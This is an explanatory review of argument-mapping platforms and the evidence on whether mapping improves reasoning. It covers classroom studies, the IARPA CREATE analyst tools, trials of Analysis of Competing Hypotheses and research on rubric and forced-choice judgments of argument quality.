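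Too few people used the debate features, and Andreev spent 2017 trying to rebuild Arbital as a blogging platform. The project ended that year. In February 2025 the forum LessWrong took over Arbital's public pages (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). It also brought back voting on claims, a feature LessWrong had once offered.

Staff at the Society Library, the nonprofit that mapped the Diablo Canyon debate, collect the arguments themselves rather than asking the people in a dispute to map it. The maps are meant for people who haven't yet made up their minds. Joyce compares these readers to a jury, and lists among the organisation's users a mediator who helps cities with ballot decisions, a senator and OpenAI's policy team. Because staff collect the arguments, the organisation doesn't need to attract a crowd, and nobody can win by bringing friends to vote. But readers depend on the staff's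 choices about what to include and how to word it, although each item keeps a history of its changes. The organisation was still working in 2026, and by then was using AI to build maps about ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon one.

### A mapped discussion against a forum

The Deliberatorium, which Mark Klein developed at MIT, has the best experimental evidence of any debate site. It uses Kunz and Rittel's issue-based maps and calls the possible answers "ideas". Each post must make a single point, and users put it in the right place on the map. Other people can rate or edit the post only after a moderator certifies it.

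In 2012 Klein, Paolo Spada, Raffaele Calabretta, Luca Iandoli and Ivana Quinto tested the Deliberatorium with supporters of Italy's Democratic Party. Participants were asked to propose reforms to the national electoral law (Klein, Spada and Paulson, *From shouting matches to argument maps*, 2023). Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) reports that the researchers randomly divided 640 volunteers into four groups of 160, balanced by age, sex and similar traits. Two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used an ordinary forum with a similar-looking interface. The discussions lasted three weeks, followed by a week of non-binding voting.

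Of the 640 people who enrolled, 373 logged in at least once and 194 (30 per cent) posted something. By a common rule of thumb, only 1 per cent of a typical site's users create content. Map users stayed as long and were as active each day as forum users, although the researchers had expected the extra work of mapping to drive people away. Map users also rated significantly more posts than forum users, possibly because a post with a single point is easier to rate.

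| | Map groups | Forum groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 78 | 290 |
| Moderation during the discussion | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Work afterwards to turn the discussion into a map | None | 160 hours |
| Total staff time per idea | 32 minutes | 34 minutes |

The forum produced nearly four times as many ideas, but the map had more than twice as many arguments per idea. Participedia reports the conclusion that maps are better suited to large groups that have plenty of ideas and struggle to argue about them than to small brainstorming groups. However, the map would have needed about 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forum's total, so the forum may have produced more arguments too.

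The map groups took 42 hours of staff time and the forum groups 163, but the forum groups took longer only because the researchers wanted a map of the forum at the end. A party that only wanted its members to talk could have run the forum with three hours of moderation. The two methods took almost the same staff time per idea, though the map's ideas came with more arguments attached. Mapping might take less staff time per idea in a longer discussion, since most of the moderation took place in the first week, while people were learning the format.

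There is less evidence about whether people liked it. Klein noticed no major problems with the format, Calabretta found the deliberation surprisingly good, and map users reportedly treated other opinions with more respect. These are mostly the organisers' impressions. According to Participedia, the interface is bulky and hard to navigate, and a moderator could put a post somewhere its author didn't intend.

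Each side had only two groups, and people in a group respond to one another, so one talkative member or one strict moderator could have shifted the totals considerably. The participants were volunteers from the same party who knew they were in an experiment. People who disagree more deeply may be less patient with a moderator who tells them their post isn't an argument. The trial had no clear effect on the party's policy, and according to Participedia, few organisations have adopted the Deliberatorium since.

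### What votes can and can't check

Voting can be a good way to find the truth. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of five is right about 68 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has a 40 per cent chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

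Debate sites often fail to meet these conditions. Few voters could know whether the bridge gauge was out of calibration, and those who guess will mostly rely on the same few sentences. Voters who see earlier ratings are no longer independent. The haulage firm could also ask all its drivers to sign up and vote. Ordinary readers are much better at judging things like whether the objection is relevant or clearly worded, so a crowd's rating is more informative on those questions.

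Ratings would be more useful if highly rated claims were at least the ones that survive attack. *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* tested this on 4,365 trees of arguments from Kialo, averaging about 29 arguments each. The researchers computed which arguments in each tree survive attack (the grounded extension), then which would seem to survive to a hurried reader who saw only the first five. They scored the overlap between the two sets from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

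The average overlap was 0.17 when the reader took the oldest claims first, wherever they were in the tree. It rose to 0.20 when the reader followed each thread to its end before starting another, and to 0.22 when the reader also took the highest-rated replies first. The overlap was bound to be low after five claims, but keeping replies next to the claims they answer raised it more than sorting by votes did.

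Surviving attack is a weak test on such sites, because an argument that nobody has answered survives automatically. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) found that the position of unanswered claims largely determined where the surviving arguments were in Kialo's debates. Even when they left unanswered claims out of the count, those claims affected the verdicts on the arguments above them.

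A debate site is more useful as a record of what people have and haven't said. A newcomer can look under the gauge reading, see that somebody has already raised calibration, and reply there instead of raising it again. A missing argument is also easier to spot on a map than in a long forum thread, although the Italian forum's 290 ideas suggest that a tidy map can leave out a lot. If an objection has nothing beneath it, readers can see that nobody has answered it, but they can't tell whether it has no good answer or whether nobody who knew one opened that branch.

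## Whether mapping makes students reason better

People who read an argument map still have to judge whether each objection is any good. Many teachers believe that practice at drawing maps improves this judgment, and they have tested the idea on students since the late 1990s. Most of the studies found gains, but it is hard to say how much the maps contributed, because students who drew them often also got more practice, more feedback or keener teachers.

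### The Melbourne courses

Tim van Gelder's group at the University of Melbourne built its courses on the psychologist Anders Ericsson's theory of deliberate practice, which holds that people become experts through a lot of practice designed to improve a particular skill. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, tested whether the theory applies to argument. Students practised for 12 weeks with the group's mapping program, Reason!Able. At the start and end of the semester, they took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. The better of their two scores counted for 5 per cent of their mark, so that they would try hard both times.

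Scores rose by about 20 per cent, or nearly four questions. The group reported gains of about 0.8 standard deviations semester after semester. This effect size compares the same students before and after the course, not with a separate group, so it also includes any effects of other things that happened in those months, such as growing older, attending other classes and having already taken a version of the test.

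Van Gelder had designed the course, the software and the exercises, and some of the gain might have come from his enthusiasm as the founder. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes a test of this. He worked at nearby Monash University, whose philosophers had doubted the Melbourne results, agreed to compare gains and found that their own students gained much less. Twardy, a fairly inexperienced teacher, then took over the Melbourne lectures, and the students gained 0.72, about 90 per cent of the earlier figure. The gain evidently didn't depend on van Gelder giving the lectures, but the test wasn't fully independent of him, since he still taught two of the nine tutorials.

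### How much students would have gained anyway

None of these courses had a proper control group, so the only way to estimate the normal gain is to look at other students. *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?* (Álvarez Ortiz, 2007), a thesis that van Gelder supervised, pooled 119 findings from 52 studies of undergraduates. Each finding is one group's average gain on a multiple-choice test, converted to a gain per semester.

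| What students took | Findings | Gain per semester | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| University courses with no philosophy or critical thinking | 55 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Philosophy | 6 | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| Critical thinking in a philosophy department, without maps | 16 | 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Critical thinking in another department | 5 | 0.40 | 0.08 to 0.71 |
| Critical thinking with argument mapping | 10 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
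| The same, with a lot of mapping practice | 7 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

On these figures, Melbourne's gain of 0.8 has three parts. Students would probably have gained about 0.12 just by spending a semester at university, and an ordinary course in critical thinking would have added about 0.22. Anything special about the Melbourne method could have contributed at most the remaining 0.46, which is a little over half the gain, or about two questions out of 34 on the California test.

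The seven findings in the last row seem to be among the ten in the row above, because the counts add up to 119 only if they are. If all ten had equal weight, the other three, which had less practice, would average about 0.45, not far above the 0.34 for courses without maps. This is only a rough estimate, because Álvarez Ortiz weighted the findings by sample size, but it suggests that mapping adds little unless students do a lot of it.

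*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports an average gain of about 0.7 from 26 studies, many of them unpublished, which is much the same as in the earlier, smaller pool. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity and the teachers were good at it, the average was 0.85. But the students with and without maps attended different universities, had different teachers and sometimes took different tests, and pooling the studies doesn't remove that weakness. Van Gelder says nobody had run the large randomised trial that would settle the matter.

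### A seminar at Princeton

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study with a comparison group. It followed 105 first-year Princeton University students through a 12-week seminar, which ran seven times with 15 students each. In class, students worked in twos and threes to map passages from professional philosophy, with help from three instructors. They spent another five and a half hours a week on mapping homework, which they could revise after advice from the instructors before receiving detailed written comments. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, mostly students who had wanted a place in the seminar but hadn't got one.

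Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and the end. Seminar students answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the other students 0.48 more. The difference of about 2.1 questions corresponds to the study's effect size of 0.71.

That figure isn't directly comparable with Melbourne's, because it is the difference divided by the spread of the students' gains rather than of their scores. Students' scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 at the start, and dividing by that gives about 0.52. The seminar group also began 1.5 questions behind, and in both groups weaker students tended to improve more. Once Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage was 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 standard deviations. That is still a useful improvement, given that the test looked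 nothing like the coursework.

The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the test. Cullen and colleagues criticise the California test because its two versions aren't equivalent and share some questions. They also cite research by Neil Thomason and others in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions after mapping courses. The effects on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. If the same ratio held for the Melbourne courses, their effect of 0.8 would fall to less than 0.3 on LSAT questions.

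The Princeton team also compared essays. Fifteen seminar students and 44 students from a large introductory lecture course read the same texts and wrote on the same topics. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay scored its structure, its accuracy and the student's understanding of the arguments. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average, and 81 per cent of them scored above the average essay from the lecture course. With so few essays, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48 standard deviations. Only one person graded the essays, so we don't know whether another grader would have agreed.

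Princeton's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, so the study compared seminar students with others who had wanted to join. This was a sensible substitute, and the two groups had similar test scores and planned similar majors. But they may not have tried equally hard on the second test, because the seminar students had spent a semester on a course they rated 4.9 out of 5, while most of the others were taking the test for a $20 payment.

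### Studies that found little or nothing

Several trials of other mapping tools gave weaker results. *A critical review of argument visualization tools* (van den Braak, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2006) examined how researchers had tested four programs, including Reason!Able. Only one experiment clearly met the review's standard for a fair comparison, and it detected no benefit.

That experiment used Belvedere, a program for teaching scientific argument. Its developers randomly assigned 60 students to three groups of 20. The students worked in pairs on an unsolved scientific problem. One group recorded the evidence for and against each hypothesis in a graph, another in a table and the third in plain text. The students then took a multiple-choice test, and each pair wrote an essay. The table users did best, followed by the graph users and then the text users, but none of the differences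 was statistically significant.

The result is weaker evidence against diagrams than it may seem. With 20 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or more. For the essays, with ten pairs in each group, the effect had to be about 1.3 standard deviations. The students had also only just started using the program. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, or one that takes a semester to develop.

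In a semester-long study, 33 law students used Questmap, which draws issue-based maps, for five assignments in groups of three or four. Another 40 did the same assignments alone by conventional methods. On a practice exam without the software, the Questmap users averaged 5.15 and the others 4.50, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The students had chosen their own groups, and the study couldn't separate the effect of mapping from that of working with classmates. The maps also didn't become more elaborate during the semester.

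Convince Me did produce a significant effect, but on an unusual measure: how well students' beliefs matched their own arguments. Users link evidence to hypotheses, and the program predicts from the links how strongly they should believe each hypothesis. Ten Berkeley undergraduates used it and ten used pencil and paper. Those who used the program had beliefs that matched their arguments better, even on a later test without it. This is an improvement in consistency, but someone who enters only the evidence for a false hypothesis can be perfectly consistent in believing it.

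An early study of the Melbourne method has a different flaw. Fifty-three students took a mapping course and 32 took a traditional one. The mapping students' improvement was statistically significant and the other group's wasn't, but the researchers never tested whether one group had improved more than the other. Similar gains can be significant in one group and not in the other, especially when one group is smaller.

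Van den Braak and colleagues still thought it reasonable to assume that the tools help, because most results pointed the same way. That agreement would be more convincing if the studies had had different weaknesses. The people who built a tool often ran its trials, and the students using it often got extra help or company. Both would push most results in the tools' favor even if the diagrams did nothing.

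Research on computer-supported group work gives a similarly weak result for maps. TUM Clearinghouse's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students' argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* summarises a 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer of 12 experiments. Argument maps improved the quality of students' arguments by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result came from only two studies and wasn't statistically significant. Scripts that told students what to do at each stage of a discussion improved quality by 0.91 standard deviations in five studies. Two studies of maps are too few to show that scripts work better, but students can evidently learn to argue better without drawing maps.

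Research since then has grown but has not become much more rigorous. Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025), in *Charting the field*, reviewed 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education, found in a February 2024 search. They classed 34 as quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment, and none as a randomised trial. Twenty-six had fewer than 50 participants. Only 18 used maps mainly to teach reasoning or argument, while 21 used them to plan essays or understand texts. Their *Correction* (2026) replaced the first sentence of the abstract and did not change the results.

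### Diagrams, practice, feedback and enrolment

To test the diagram itself, a study has to give another group the same teaching without it. Dwyer (2011), in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, came close to this. One group took a six-week critical-thinking course that used argument maps, another took a course that used hierarchical outlines, which show support by indenting claims instead of using boxes and arrows, and a third had no training. Both trained groups did better than the untrained one on inductive reasoning. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from sorting claims into a hierarchy, which a student can do with a word processor, though it doesn't prove that maps and outlines work equally well.

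Many other trials compare mapping with no instruction. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2012), in *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking*, assigned 74 psychology students to an eight-week online mapping course or to no instruction. Dwyer reports that students who took an online course of this kind did better on argument analysis and on critical thinking overall. Such a trial can show that a course works, but not that the maps were necessary for it to work.

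Van Gelder has always said that diagrams aren't enough, and in a 2006 blog post called practice the most important ingredient and complained that other teachers kept the maps, cut the practice and got poor results. Melbourne students averaged about ten hours of mapping in the software over the semester, and those who did more tended to gain more. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in practice time accounted for about a tenth of the variation in gains. This may overstate the effect of practice, since keen students probably both practise more and try harder on the test.

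Explaining every weak result by a lack of practice would make it impossible to disprove the claim that mapping improves reasoning. But van Gelder also claims that an hour of practice with maps is worth more than an hour with prose, and researchers could test that. A trial could give two groups the same passages, teachers and hours of practice, and have only one group draw maps.

Monash tried something like this, although it didn't assign students at random. From 2004 to 2006 it taught one critical-thinking course in a different way each semester and measured gains on the California test. Students who used Reason!Able gained 0.22, compared with 0.19 for students on the standard course. Those who did mapping exercises on a website that immediately marked their answers right or wrong gained 0.45. But another class gained 0.40 without any maps. In its lectures, students voted on multiple-choice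 questions, tried to persuade a neighbour and voted again. Each class had only 40 to 65 students, so chance could explain the differences in gains. Still, the two methods with the largest gains both let students find out quickly whether they were right.

Maps may be useful because they make feedback easier to give. Twardy's students often drew two co-premises as separate reasons, a mistake that a teacher could easily miss in an essay but would see at once on a map. When a map broke the Rabbit Rule, the marker could write "RR" beside it and leave the student to find the missing premise. In *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, van der Brugge (2018), who helped to run the Princeton study, similarly concludes that mapping probably succeeds because it helps teachers teach. A project in Melbourne in 2011 and 2012 combined mapping with other proven teaching methods in the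 hope of dramatic gains, but its results were mixed.

Good feedback is hard to get, and van Gelder describes the shortage of teachers who map well as a major obstacle. He hoped software would provide feedback automatically, and Chang and colleagues suggest studying whether artificial intelligence could help.

Differences in who enrols are harder to rule out. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* reports that philosophers reason better than other people on average, but finds no good evidence that studying philosophy is the cause. Testing students at the start of the course doesn't fully rule out these differences because, as Álvarez Ortiz points out, students who choose philosophy may be the kind who would have improved anyway. The Princeton team reduced this risk by recruiting a comparison group of students who had also wanted to take the seminar, and the seminar students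 still gained more. Differences in who enrols therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole effect in that study.

The most plausible explanation is that students improve when they analyse many arguments and someone corrects their mistakes, and that maps make both easier. It is still uncertain how much the diagram itself adds. Cullen and colleagues say that their study can't separate the diagram's effect from that of the intensive teaching, since no group got equally intensive training without maps. They planned laboratory experiments to compare people who studied diagrams with people who studied matching prose descriptions.

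### Training a reasoner and checking an argument

The California test and the LSAT questions measure how well students reason without a map after months of drawing them. That suits a teacher, who wants the skill to last after students stop using the software, but it doesn't show whether a map helps a reader spot a bad argument. To test that, researchers would have to give people arguments whose flaws are already known, some as maps and some as prose, and compare how often they judge each format correctly.

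The test would need sound arguments as well as flawed ones. Suppose someone reads ten of each in prose and rejects six of the flawed arguments and two of the sound ones, which makes 14 correct verdicts out of 20. With maps, the same person rejects nine of the flawed arguments and five of the sound ones, which is still 14 correct verdicts. The maps have made the reader more suspicious but no more accurate. The MITRE experiment, in which readers judged one article more harshly after mapping it, can't rule this out because both of its articles contained deliberate flaws.

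Dwyer tested how reading a map affects memory rather than reasoning. Students who studied arguments as maps recalled more of them immediately afterwards than students who studied them as text. Better recall could help a reader keep track of a long dispute. But the benefit applies to bad arguments as much as good ones, and readers may be more likely to believe a bad argument they remember clearly.

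Training is also a slow way to check arguments. The Princeton seminar aimed for at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours over the semester, and its students were already among the strongest in the country. A council that had to decide about a bridge next month couldn't train its members like this, though it could hire someone with the training.

The feedback that seems to produce the gains also depends on somebody knowing the right answer. Princeton's instructors had read the papers closely and often gave students a model map to compare with their own, and the Monash website stored the correct map for every exercise. Nobody has a model map for a new argument about a real dispute, and the argument's author may be trying to hide the weak step.

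## Tests with intelligence analysts and the problem of scoring them

Intelligence analysts judging whether a country is building a weapon have no correct answer to check against, as students do when they compare their argument maps with a teacher's, and may wait years to learn whether they were right. American and British agencies have tried to help them with structured analytic techniques, fixed procedures for laying out hypotheses, evidence and assumptions, but there is little evidence that these work. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, cites a review of the 12 techniques in a US government handbook. Researchers had studied only six of them, only three of those credibly, and only one of the three had consistently worked in experiments.

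### Four platforms and an abandoned test

In January 2017 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence services, launched the CREATE programme. It paid four university teams to develop software for reasoning in groups. IARPA wanted the quality of reasoning to improve by a Cohen's d of at least 0.25 by the end of the first phase, 0.5 by the end of the second and 1.0 by the end of the third. Korb and colleagues, whose BARD was one of the four systems, call the last target ambitious, because structured techniques have rarely had such a large effect.

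Boicu, Marcu and colleagues (2018), in *Co-Arg*, describe the four approaches:

| System | University | What users do | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARD | Monash | Build a Bayesian network as a group | Bayesian reasoning and network building |
| Co-Arg | George Mason | Brainstorm as a group, then build their own evidence charts | A theory of evidence and chart building |
| SWARM | Melbourne | Write and discuss reports as a group | Minimal |
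| TRACE | Syracuse | Work through a problem alone, with flexible guidance | Minimal |

Co-Arg is a modern version of Wigmore's charts. In one of its training examples, users assess whether a sect called Hakka has the expertise to make chemical weapons. A source with a good record says that one member has a chemistry degree. Users rate this report "very likely" to be true, but rate the step from a degree to weapons expertise only "likely". Co-Arg takes the lower rating, so it rates the claim about expertise "likely". This is Pollock's weakest-link rule, under which a long chain of uncertain steps can be rated as likely as a single step.

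The forecasting company Good Judgment and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran an independent test of all four systems. For each problem, volunteers chose one of the systems, a version of Google Docs for individuals, or a version for teams. According to Korb and colleagues, the volunteers received no significant payment, and so many dropped out that the testers ended the test early without any statistically useful data. Volunteers dropped out whichever system they were using, and the dropout rate during training was roughly proportional to the length of the training. In preliminary studies by the teams that built the systems, up to half the participants had left each week. At that rate, about 31 of 1,000 volunteers would remain after five weeks.

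Even a completed test would have been hard to interpret, because the volunteers chose their own systems. If the people who were best at probability had picked BARD, it would have looked better than it was. Korb and colleagues report that IARPA wasn't very worried about losing the less committed participants, since it meant to offer the tools only to analysts who wanted them. That makes sense for measuring how well willing users perform, but such a test doesn't show how much of their performance is due to the software.

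Boicu and colleagues had described CREATE as a four-and-a-half-year effort, which would have taken it to mid-2021, but according to IARPA it ended in February 2020. There is no independent comparison of the platforms, so the evidence for each comes mainly from the team that built it.

### SWARM and TRACE

The SWARM team calls its technique "Contending Analyses". In the 2017 testing described by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, each user of the team's platform wrote a report giving an answer and the reasoning behind it. Users then commented on one another's reports, edited them and rated them from 0 to 100. The platform ranked the reports by average rating, and the group used the top one as the template for its final report.

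None of these steps involves drawing a map. This is surprising, because Tim van Gelder, the first author on the team's main study, had spent about two decades promoting argument mapping. SWARM's users write ordinary prose, so they don't have to separate co-premises from independent reasons, supply unstated premises or decide exactly which claim an objection attacks. The platform relies on other group members to notice gaps that a map is meant to expose. It also avoids the long training that drove volunteers away from other systems.

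*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) tested whether groups of professional analysts write better-reasoned reports on SWARM than with their organisations' usual methods and tools. The effect size was 1.37 in SWARM's favour, well above CREATE's final target. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average SWARM report scored higher for reasoning than about 91 per cent of the reports written the usual way.

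This is a very large effect for professionals, who presumably had less room to improve than students. But the comparison tested the whole package, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from Contending Analyses and how much from the group or the software. The study also scored the reports on the quality of their reasoning, and a well-reasoned report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

In April 2020, about 100 researchers from Australia's eight leading universities spent three weeks using SWARM to analyse how the country could relax its COVID-19 restrictions. Their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, went to the health minister and the chief medical officer. IARPA presents this as an example of CREATE's value. The project is good evidence that busy experts will use the platform when the question matters to them, but nobody wrote a second report without SWARM, so we can't tell whether the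 platform improved the first.

The TRACE team at Syracuse University tested whether a technique should make people follow its steps in a set order. Some participants reasoned without help, some used a technique with a fixed sequence, and some used TRACE, which is more flexible. The TRACE users reasoned best. The participants were Americans with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, so professional analysts might respond differently. Still, the result suggests that a technique can have too much structure as well as too little. Like SWARM's result, it concerns the quality of the reasoning, not how often people were right.

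### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The best-known technique with a fixed order of steps is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to trust it too much. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well don't help to choose between them, so the analyst removes them or moves them down the table. The analyst then treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely, however much evidence supports the others. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future observations that would support or undermine it.

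Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in ACH and told them to use it. The other half had no training in ACH and could use any method.

Everyone got the same puzzle, about a man captured at random in a region with four tribes. The Acanda made up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20 per cent, the Conda 30 per cent and the Dengo 45 per cent. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. If the 12 facts are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda.

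| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |

(The totals vary because some untrained analysts didn't write down enough to assess.)

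ACH made hardly any difference to accuracy, which was 36 per cent for the analysts who used it and 33 per cent for the untrained analysts. Neither group did much better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 24 percentage points in favour of the untrained analysts to 29 in favour of ACH. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic improvement from ACH, though a smaller, useful improvement is still possible.

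ACH led analysts to think about which evidence mattered, as Heuer intended, but it has no step for prior probabilities, which were crucial in this puzzle. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how well the 12 facts alone fit that tribe, and on this measure the Acanda and the Conda are almost equal. The man is much more likely to be Conda only because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda. An analyst who weighed the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population figures would have had little reason to choose the right tribe.

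A defender of ACH could reply that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues answer that a tidy puzzle should be easier for analysts using ACH than a real case, in which sources may be unreliable or lying. Their answer is only partly convincing, because one of ACH's main purposes is to make analysts consider explanations they might have missed, and the puzzle supplied all four explanations.

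The trained analysts also didn't follow the technique closely. Only five of the 25 chose a tribe by counting just the evidence against each one, while 19 counted the evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think counting both sides has advantages, because it doesn't discard relevant information. The British defence ministry's handbook departs from ACH too. Under its method, analysts judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, score that likelihood and add up the scores. Bayes' theorem uses the same likelihoods but multiplies them instead of adding them. The experiment is therefore a better test of ACH as agencies use it than of ACH as Heuer designed it.

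Earlier studies were smaller still. Lehner and Cheikes, who had also worked on MITRE's experiment with Toulmin maps, teamed up with two colleagues to test ACH on 24 people. ACH reduced confirmation bias in those with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. In another study, all nine groups of three students used ACH, so there was no group without it for comparison. A third study, of 27 junior engineers, compared ACH with two techniques that aren't mainly for testing hypotheses.

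Heuer argued in a 2009 lecture that techniques like his should be tested by the quality of the analysis rather than its accuracy, because intelligence estimates are only probabilities and circumstances change. SWARM and TRACE did judge quality, but this works only if judges can recognise good analysis.

### Marking reports against the official standards

The US intelligence services have an official definition of good analysis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, reformers wrote it into Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its nine standards of "analytic tradecraft" include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly and logically. A unit in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence marks reports against these standards using a rubric, a list of criteria that describes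 what earns each mark.

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers have called this a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the rules will be more accurate. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman split the bet into three assumptions: that different markers apply the standards in the same way, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments tested the first two.

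In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students marked 27 reports that members of the SWARM team had written about six reasoning problems. Three students marked each report on eight criteria, from poor (0 points) to excellent (3 points). The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when markers' scores are perfectly consistent and 0 when scores for the same report are no more alike than scores for different reports. The correlation was 0.29, but it fell to 0 when the researchers combined the same marks using different weights for the criteria.

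For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 36 new students to mark the 13 reports on which markers had agreed least. Before marking, the students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on marks for a practice report. Agreement then rose to 0.61 for the ten reports with three markers. The students' scores also correlated more strongly with the SWARM team's own ratings, at 0.61 compared with 0.29 in the first experiment.

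These improvements are uncertain. With only ten reports, the agreement of 0.61 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.89. The researchers had also picked the reports with the worst agreement, which would probably have improved somewhat on a second try anyway. In addition, students who had practised together then marked the same report. If one group became strict and another lenient, the members of each group would agree about their own report and the two reports would get different scores, which the calculation would count as reliable marking even if the reports were equally good.

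Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found that practice barely improved the reliability of a single marker's scores, and they advise against having one person assess a report alone. Practice helped students agree on how well a report handled uncertainty and alternatives, but the students still disagreed a good deal about its sources and logic, which matter most for telling whether an argument holds.

Their benchmark for good reasoning also came from the SWARM team, whose members had written the reports. The team had relevant expertise and knew the problems well, but agreement with it isn't independent evidence of quality. The rubric also doesn't measure truth directly. One criterion is titled "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but its three levels, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", describe how definite a judgment is. A wrong judgment could therefore get full marks if it was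 stated confidently.

### Choosing the better of two arguments

Choosing the better of two arguments may be easier than giving either a score. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* to test the link between good reasoning and true answers. Eighteen teams of five to 21 people had 48 hours to solve a set of problems with known answers, including logic puzzles, probability questions and photographs whose location they had to identify. They wrote 279 arguments, averaging 162 words. Raters read a problem, saw two teams' arguments side by side and chose the one that justified its answer better.

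The 218 novices, recruited through Mechanical Turk, chose the argument with the more accurate answer 62.2 per cent of the time. Six experts, who had all taught logic, did so 74.4 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. The gap between the groups is slightly misleading, because the novices judged all 17 problems and the experts judged only nine. On those nine, using a slightly different measure of accuracy, the novices scored 66 per cent and the experts 76 per cent.

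The raters also agreed with each other fairly often. Two novices made the same choice 71 per cent of the time, and two experts did so 81 per cent of the time. Correcting for the 50 per cent agreement expected by chance gives a kappa of about 0.41 for novices and 0.62 for experts. The median choice took novices nine seconds and experts 14, although they had usually read the arguments before.

These are averages, and results varied widely between problems. Novices preferred the more accurate answer 87 per cent of the time on one question that asked teams to criticise an argument, but only 36 per cent of the time on another of the same type. Experts did worst on a probability question about two groups of 100 people, A and B. In A, 20 per cent have a flying licence, and in B, 60 per cent do. Someone chosen at random from the 200 has no licence, and the teams had to say how likely it is that this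 person belongs to A. Since 80 people in A and 40 in B have no licence, the answer is 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent.

One team set out Bayes' theorem in symbols and got 25 per cent. The calculation is correct for someone who has a licence, but the person in the question doesn't have one. A hurried reader may think this answer is more rigorous than a correct one that just counts people. Only 7 per cent of the answers to this question were right, and the experts chose the more accurate of two arguments 44 per cent of the time.

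Raters may also have done well on some problems by working out the answer themselves. They could see the problem and could usually tell each team's answer from its argument, so a rater who knew the answer could pick the right team without following its reasoning. On one visual puzzle, which 94 per cent of teams solved, novices chose the more accurate answer 98 per cent of the time. Solving the problem oneself is a sensible way to judge answers to a puzzle, but it wouldn't help with a question the rater couldn't answer.

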